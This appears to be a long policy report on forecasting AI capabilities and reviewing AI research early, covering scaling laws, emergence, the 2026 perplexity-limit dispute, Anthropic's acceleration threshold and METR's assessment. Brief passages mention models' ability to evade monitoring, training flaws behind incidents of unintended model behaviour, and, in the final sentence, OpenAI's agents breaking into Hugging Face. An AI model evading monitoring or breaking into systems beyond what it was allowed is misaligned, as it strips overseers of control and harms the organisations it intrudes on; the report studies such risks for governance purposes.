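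The formula does not show what a model with a loss of 1.81 can do that one with a loss of 1.94 cannot. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a dangerous ability may affect very little of it. Suppose the answers to one kind of problem make up one token in 100,000. If a model goes from hopeless to perfect at these problems, and its loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0, its overall loss falls by only 0.00003, which is too little to notice on the curve. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in ability. They compared this to the steady growth of an economy, which does not reveal the inventions behind it.

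### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani et al., 2022) collected cases in which smaller models failed at a task and larger ones suddenly succeeded. The GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do two- and three-digit arithmetic below about 13 billion parameters. If abilities really appear this way, nobody can forecast them by extrapolating from small models.

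Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of scoring method had produced many of these jumps in measured ability. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed cases came from two scoring methods that gave no credit for partial success. If a model gets each token right independently with probability *p*, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability *p*¹⁰, which is 0.1% when *p* is 0.5, 3% when *p* is 0.7 and 35% when *p* is 0.9. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a sudden jump when only fully correct answers count.

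The leap still matters to a reviewer, because an attack that fails halfway may do no damage. A model that completes each step of a 20-step attack with 80% reliability finishes about 1% of its attempts. At 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. An evaluator who counted only finished attacks would have had little warning at the 80% stage, but one who scored each step could have foreseen the problem. The change from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview may have come partly from gains in reliability per step.

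Better scoring does not remove every jump, though. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) reports tasks on which models performed no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, even with continuous scoring. The researchers could locate that value only because some models had already passed it.

### Forecasts from smaller models

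Researchers predict scores most accurately when both the test and the kind of model are familiar. In the 2025 conference paper *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu, Wettig and colleagues trained a series of small models using 1% of the computing power of two larger ones. They used model size and the amount of training data to predict the error on each task, then used that error to predict the score. On four multiple-choice tests, their predictions for both larger models were within two percentage points of the actual scores.

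Performance on other tasks is less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed published results and found that performance improved in the expected way in only 39% of cases. In the rest, it jumped, moved erratically or got worse with scale. A reviewer who extrapolates from small models cannot know in advance whether a dangerous ability will improve in the expected way.

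One way to get earlier warning is to give a small model extra training on the task and see whether it starts to succeed. Using this method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine (2024) could in some cases tell whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The largest training runs grew four- or fivefold a year in the early 2020s, so this would have given about a year's notice at most.

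Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted how well AI agents would perform about a year ahead. They compared six methods by hiding the results of newer models and predicting them from those of older ones. Some methods predicted a test score directly from release date or computing power. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as the rating a model earns when people compare its answers with those of other models, then used it to predict the score. Using one of these two-step methods, they forecast that by early 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and simply built agents 54%.

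In November 2025 Anthropic reported 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, and a very simple agent program using the same model solved about 74%. The forecasts were therefore about six points too high for the best agents and about twenty points too low for simple ones, although the simple program was not exactly the setup Pimpale and colleagues had in mind. They had warned that their method did not account for recent gains from having models do more reasoning before they answer.

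Errors in an estimated growth rate quickly lead to large errors in a forecast. In March 2025 the evaluator METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling every seven months, and that the best model had reached tasks that take a skilled person about an hour. METR noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but it had few data points. A later estimate of the doubling time for recent models was about three and a half months. Over fourteen months, one hour would grow to four hours at the slower rate and sixteen at the faster one.

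Epoch AI found a similar change in its index of general ability. The best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with developers starting to rely on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A trend fitted to the earlier scores would have underestimated the later ones.

All of these forecasts also extrapolate from scores on existing tests, so they cannot predict a danger that nobody has thought of.

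### Abilities that a trained model does not show

A developer may have already built a dangerous ability without knowing it, because a newly trained model may not show everything it can do. The model continues text the way such text usually continues, which is often not the way to solve a hard problem. It also does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it may fail a problem when it answers at once but solve it when it writes out the steps and builds on intermediate results.

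*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu, Reid and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding a sentence asking an OpenAI model to think step by step raised its score on a set of grade-school math problems from 10.4% to 40.7%, with no change to the model itself.

Tools can have a similar effect. In *SWE-agent* (2024), Yang, Jimenez, Wettig and colleagues let GPT-4 Turbo search through code, edit files, run tests, and try again after seeing an error message. It solved 12.5% of a set of software repair tasks, compared with 1.3% when it was given the relevant files and had to write a repair in one attempt.

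Further training can produce larger gains. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of its models with reinforcement learning in early 2025, the model's score on problems from an American math competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas had already surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). Most of the techniques matched the improvement expected from a fivefold increase in training computing power, and some matched that from a twentyfold increase. They usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

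Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. For example, a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Researchers at Nvidia later reported that longer training let a model solve problems on which the original had failed every time, so reinforcement learning probably can add abilities as well as make existing ones more reliable.

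Even rare successes at a dangerous task are useful evidence of what a model might do after more training. A single failed run tells an evaluator very little, but five successes in a thousand runs show that the model can sometimes do the task, and more training might raise that number to five hundred. Finding no successes is weaker evidence of safety, because better tools or a different prompt might still produce some.

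### How expert forecasts have fared

Expert judgment could in principle make up for what extrapolation misses, but it didn't in a 2021 forecast of AI progress in math. That August, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests a year ahead. They predicted 12.7% on a set of competition math problems, but the actual score was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). Google reached that score by training a language model on more mathematical text, having it write out its steps and taking the most common of many answers, so much of the error came from techniques like those described above.

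The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in the summer of 2022. One question was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results in July 2025.

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the same institute surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about a more worrying ability. It asked when an AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The median expert did not expect this before about 2030. When researchers made the comparison, OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done it. The experts knew the biology and the potential harm and had the exact test in front of them, but their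 median forecast was about five years too late for an event that was only months away.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress. At the end of 2024, a project called AI Digest collected forecasts for the end of 2025. The typical respondent slightly overestimated AI scores on difficult tests and underestimated AI companies' revenue. A reviewer therefore cannot correct expert forecasts just by assuming that everything will happen sooner.

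### Would a reviewer have flagged the breakthroughs?

Nobody seems to have checked how the biological rule for dual-use research of concern would have treated the research behind today's AI models. The exercise below is original and used no reviewers, so its verdicts are judgments made in hindsight. The test is whether someone at the time could reasonably have anticipated direct and seriously harmful misuse.

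| Research | What the researchers tested | What people said at the time | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer, 2017 | Translation and sentence parsing | Its inventors hoped to extend it to images, audio and video | No |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | Loss on text | Larger models would do better, perhaps in unexpected ways | No, because misuse would be indirect |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | Math, common sense and symbol puzzles | It improved reasoning, mainly in very large models | No |
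| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems, 2024 and 2025 | Math, code and science questions | OpenAI reported a "medium" weapons risk from a finished model | Possibly for the model, probably not for the method |

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as a faster way to translate. The largest version took three and a half days to train on eight chips. A reviewer at the time would have had no reason to think of software attacks or biology.

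The scaling-law papers are the hardest of the four to judge. OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019 because people might use it for spam or fake news, so a well-informed reviewer could have expected larger models to make this easier. But someone would first have to spend a great deal of money building a larger model. The requirement that misuse be direct therefore excludes the papers' contribution, even though they arguably did more than any others to persuade companies to spend that money.

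Review of the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting would also have come late. Wei, Wang, Schuurmans and colleagues demonstrated the technique systematically in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, but people playing with GPT-3 in 2020 had already noticed that it did better at arithmetic if they made it explain its steps.

Concern about misuse was already common by September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, the first widely used model trained this way to reason at length. The company's own tests suggested that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. But OpenAI learned this by testing the model, and a reviewer reading a plan to reward correct answers in math would have had to guess it. DeepSeek published a similar method four months later. When it added safety information to the version in *Nature*, after comments from peer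 reviewers, anyone could already download the model.

A looser trigger, such as flagging any paper likely to make general models more capable, would have caught all four. But it would also have flagged many other papers. The conference that published the transformer paper accepted 679 papers that year, many with the same aim. The four cases are also a biased sample, because they were chosen for having turned out to matter. A proper test would give reviewers a mix of famous and forgotten papers from the same year with the names removed, though few people in the field could read the transformer paper without recognizing it.

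### The dispute over perplexity

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers use perplexity as a shared measure in safety standards. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's loss, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

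Pachocki also published the losses of 13 OpenAI models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. A reviewer can do little with this forecast because it does not name the abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), a blog post, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

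The dates are uncertain too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one. For a given training method, a scaling law predicts the loss from the amount of text and computing power used, but it does not predict when researchers will find a better method. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the apparent acceleration. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited.

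OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea of limiting how much smarter than people AI can get on November 30. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

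Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection, with scores from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability.

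| OpenAI model | Loss, approximate | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.88 | 137 |

A limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses also differed in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also thinks loss is too easy to manipulate. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the argument that a company could adjust its training to make its loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could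 still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick. They would have more trouble if a company changed how it divides text into tokens or trained its model to predict something other than the next token, because either change could have a good technical reason.

Kaplan also objects that if companies can make progress only through reinforcement learning, they will do more of it. He thinks it carries a greater risk of teaching models to behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training exercises contributed to recent incidents.

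Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models, ability at a given perplexity has risen 52% as fast as the best open-weight score (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure the same would hold, particularly if companies shifted their effort to whatever the limit did not cover.

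Larsen and colleagues support the proposal anyway. They think an incomplete limit would still provide more time, and that developers could amend it as people found ways around it. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so progress could be very fast if a company broke the limit or someone stole the methods. Pachocki had acknowledged several of the other problems, including the difficulty of comparing companies that measure loss on different data.

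Kaplan's figures suggest that early reviewers can use loss to flag some plans for attention, but not to clear the rest. A plan for a model with a much lower loss than any before it deserves attention because the model will probably be able to do more. But a plan that doesn't lower the loss may still produce a more capable model, such as o3. Computing power has a similar weakness. Faisal reports that, according to Sam McCandlish, now at Anthropic, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, far below outside estimates.

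Kaplan would instead track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The first two are closer to what a reviewer wants to know, but developers can measure them only once the model exists. Loss is the only disputed quantity they can predict from a formula before training.

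## What early review of AI research exists, and what has it caught?

Most review of AI research happens after the work is finished. Conferences review completed papers, companies test trained models, and the laws now in force mostly apply once a developer offers a model to the public. A few schemes start earlier. In November 2026, Anthropic also based a safety decision on what it expected future models to do, which seems to be the closest any AI company has publicly come to early review.

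### Conferences and journals

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering possible harms as well as benefits. Authors usually wrote the statement after the experiments, so it was unlikely to change their research. The conference received more than 9,000 submissions that year. Reviewers judged them on technical merit but could flag ethical problems. The program chairs sent specialist ethics reviewers about a dozen flagged papers that were otherwise good enough to accept, and rejected four of them.

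*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020), one of the accepted papers, introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. Brown and colleagues discussed disinformation, spam and phishing, as the conference required. By the time the paper won a best-paper award, OpenAI had been giving customers access to the model for months. The requirement worked in that the authors named the danger, but nobody was responsible for deciding how to respond to it.

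NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. Ashurst, Hine, Sedille and Carlier (2022), who collected the 2020 statements for *AI Ethics Statements*, concluded that authors needed better incentives and clearer guidance. The conference also expanded its ethics review in 2021, and technical reviewers flagged about 265 of some 9,100 submissions, or 3%. That is roughly 20 times the share that ethics reviewers saw in 2020, but the two shares aren't comparable because the chairs in 2020 sent ethics reviewers only papers they might accept. The concerns ranged from privacy and biased data to harmful applications, so neither year's figure measures dangerous capability.

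Journals matter less in AI than in biology because most AI researchers publish at conferences or online. In *Applied Biosafety*, Hurst and Bobier reported that about half of leading life-sciences journals had a policy on dual-use research, compared with 22% of AI journals. These figures cover only policies, so they don't show whether editors at either kind of journal caught anything.

### A condition on grants

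Stanford's Ethics and Society Review reviews projects before the research begins. Researchers seeking money from a participating grant program must describe the risks their project poses to society and commit to ways of reducing them. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The researchers cannot receive the money until they complete the process.

*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues, 2021) evaluates the first year of an ethics review panel for an AI grant program. The panel considered 41 proposals and eventually approved all of them. It most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the choice of people consulted, dual use and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% felt that the process had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing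 to go through it again. The sample was small, and there was no comparison group.

A panel that approves every proposal can still be useful, since researchers may have improved their plans to satisfy it. Stanford has since extended the process to other grant programs, but the main published evidence of its effect still comes from the pilot. Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research fund, also asks applicants about AI and possible misuse before it awards a grant.

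Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, suggested assessing risks at the start of AI research more generally. Researchers could then drop a dangerous line of work or monitor it more closely, which would reduce the need to restrict publication later. Whittlestone and Ovadya also identified the main difficulty, which is that much AI research develops very general abilities. Another difficulty is that grant conditions don't apply to privately funded companies.

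### What happened with GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only the smallest of its four versions. The company worried about spam, fake news, impersonation and phishing. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. OpenAI made each decision itself, after consulting outside researchers and watching for misuse.

Whittlestone and Ovadya report that the decision drew open criticism from prominent researchers, though others in the AI community welcomed the discussion it started. One of the critics, Zachary Lipton, suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype. The futility argument gained support in August 2019, when two graduate students from Brown University released their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

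The widespread misuse that people feared did not happen. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Brown and colleagues reported in 2020 that people on the forums they monitored had discussed misusing GPT-2, but that there had been few experiments and no successful deployments. The delayed release can't explain this, because anyone could download the full model after November 2019. GPT-2 was probably too weak and unreliable to be much help to a propagandist who could hire writers.

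OpenAI's warning was a false alarm about GPT-2 but roughly right about its successors. In May 2024 the company reported disrupting five covert influence operations that used its models, which were by then far better than GPT-2. None of the operations appeared to have gained much of an audience from using them. Someone who judged the warning only by what GPT-2 did would have wrongly dismissed the risk from later models.

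### Company review before publication

In 2019 Google said that it reviewed research for potential abuse before making it available. According to Whittlestone and Ovadya, the factors it considered included the scale of benefits and harms, how unusual the work was, and what could reduce the risk. No AI company appears to publish a regular count of papers it has delayed or changed because of potential abuse.

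Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold research. In April 2025, Heikkilä and Morris reported in the *Financial Times* article *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting. Current and former staff described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Withholding a paper to protect a product slows the spread of a capability as much as withholding it for safety, but the company may release the paper when its competitors catch up, whether or not publication has become safer.

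Safety and commercial reasons for withholding research can be hard to separate. In November 2026, Anthropic removed evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A company would have reason to keep such information from spreading if it were worried about safety or if it had shares to sell. Whittlestone and Ovadya had recommended well-established procedures for publication decisions, partly to prevent laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

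### Withholding attacks on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

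The discoveries led both companies to bring forward their own move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This kind of cryptography rests on different mathematics and is meant to resist quantum computers. The companies also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Anthropic had published the methods behind an earlier discovery. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. If that is why the company published these methods and withheld the others, then an effect on systems in use is a fairly good trigger for review at publication.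 Reviewers can check whether anyone relies on an algorithm much more easily than they can forecast what a stranger might do with a paper.

NSABB's similar plan for the H5N1 papers failed partly because nobody had a way to give the withheld details to the people who needed them. Vaccine researchers and health officials wanted to know the mutations. Most organizations can replace vulnerable encryption without knowing how an attack works, so the cryptography findings are easier to withhold without blocking the defense.

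Secrecy still had drawbacks. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) describes two government notices issued on December 2. In one, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Independent cryptographers cannot check a result they have not seen, although Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

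Nobody seems to have predicted these attacks by reviewing a research plan. The companies found them by testing models and then reviewed what to publish. Testing before release gave defenders some warning, but perhaps not much. If two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, a third may too.

### How capability thresholds work

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires stronger safeguards. The developer first describes a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. It then tests its models for signs of that ability, often without testing the full task. If a model reaches the threshold, or the developer can't rule out that it has, the developer must strengthen its safeguards, for example by filtering the model's answers or tightening security for its weights.

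The three best-known frameworks all have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The table describes OpenAI's April 2025 version, Google DeepMind's September 2025 version, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

| Company | Threshold for AI research | When it matters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" if a model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would; "critical" if it could fully automate research or speed it up fivefold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: during development too | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
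| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster AI progress than in the past, or full automation of a research team's work | Before release, and before large-scale internal use of the most advanced models | The company's own governance bodies |
| Anthropic | A doubled pace of progress partly due to AI, or a model able to replace all its research staff at competitive cost | When the company observes or expects the doubling | The company, with outside review of its risk reports |

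These thresholds have led to more action than conference review has. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Both companies then used similar safeguards for many of their leading models. In September 2026 OpenAI said its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

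In each of these cases, the company flagged a model it had already trained. No published threshold applies to a single research proposal, such as a plan to reward models for solving a new kind of problem. Companies do make some forecasts. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for instance, Anthropic considered whether further training was likely to bring a model to a threshold before the next full round of tests. But this forecast started with an existing model, and decisions under the policy were mainly about whether the company could deploy or store that model.

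Anthropic has since changed what its thresholds commit it to. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each capability level to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, from February 2026, moved away from that approach. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee expected some readers to be upset at the loss of "hard commitments" but pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry measures, which are more demanding, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

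### Anthropic's November 2026 decision

Anthropic's threshold for faster progress is unusual because the company can meet it before any model shows the effect. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) lists two main conditions. The company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation, rather than more computing power or other resources, must plausibly explain the change. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers found the original wording unclear.

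Doubling progress means making as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise make in two, which is different from doubling each researcher's output. In June, for example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. That increase would meet the threshold only if the models also improved twice as fast.

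The words "or expect" matter because a company cannot immediately see a change in its rate of progress. Suppose the rate doubles and stays doubled. Six months later, an analyst who measures progress over the previous year will average six slow months with six fast ones and find a rate only 1.5 times the old one. The full doubling will not appear in the measurement until a year after the change. Research also takes time to reach the model that benefits from it, which adds a further delay.

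*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of Anthropic's filings for its planned sale of shares, across which the company's position changed. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace and its expectations for future models, which it distinguished from what it had observed in current models.

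A day before that last filing, Anthropic had published test results for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the test results concerned a particular model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research. Testing Mythos 5.2 alone could not have led to the November decision.

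Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so outsiders have little basis for judging the forecast. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose risks fully and a commercial reason to appear to be pulling ahead, and these filings could reflect both.

The decision's effects so far are unclear. According to Zinner, Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Its policy calls for recording critical AI development activity, using AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, pursuing more ambitious security research, and systematically checking how its models behave. None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop the research that led it to expect the acceleration. The company separately plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027,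 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### METR's assessment

METR had been checking Anthropic's judgment for months. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought was too small and too poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI fully automated it.

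The public version of Anthropic's August report described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate for that figure but gave readers little indication of how close it was to 2.

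METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

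For its larger assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of general ability to compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

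| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Scores on Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure it gets when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its competitors' models. Which explanation is right matters because a company whose pace had risen by only 40% would be well short of the threshold.

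METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but stresses that this is uncertain. If the pace is now 1.9 times what it was, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. This calculation assumes that the contributions add together, which they may not. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the change. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

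Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in this project or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She also estimated how much AI must be helping researchers. Better models come from better methods and more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress, and she estimates two to three times as fast. If progress in methods depends equally on research labor *L* and computing power for experiments *C*, it is proportional to √(*LC*), so speeding it up two- or threefold with the same *C* takes four to nine times as much effective labor. After allowing for discoveries getting harder, she estimates roughly ten times as much.

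Anthropic staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speedup, which Cotra finds surprisingly consistent with her estimate. This agreement only weakly supports her estimate, because METR had already criticized Anthropic for relying on this kind of self-report. Her estimate is also sensitive to her assumptions. If labor mattered more than experiments, a much smaller speedup would produce the same progress.

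METR's findings surprised some people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was less surprised because Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier.

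The public cannot check the strongest evidence on either side. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include forecasts for future models, the most useful evidence for judging a decision based on expectation. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

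Anthropic announced its decision five days after METR published its assessment. The timing suggests that the assessment may have influenced it, but the company had already said the threshold was imminent before then. Even so, METR examined unreleased models and internal research data, identified an understatement in a public safety report, and publicly disagreed with the company. Few outside reviewers of AI research have had that opportunity. However, METR conducted its review at Anthropic's invitation and had no power to make the company change a research plan.

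### What the law covers

The European Union's AI Act exempts most research. It does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before a developer puts it on the market or into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also exempts models made and used solely for scientific research. A company can therefore do much of its capability research before most of the Act's duties apply.

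One duty can begin during training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, or after learning that it will. The duty is triggered by the amount of computation, and the Commission does not decide whether the training should go ahead. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice also agree to run lighter tests at chosen points during development.

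California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and send state officials summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including models the public cannot yet use. But the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If McCandlish is right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so some duties that depend on an individual model's size may not apply to them.

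*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI news publication Transformer, describes two proposals in Congress that would act at different stages. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. By then the company would have finished training the model, and its staff could already be using it, as OpenAI's staff were when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

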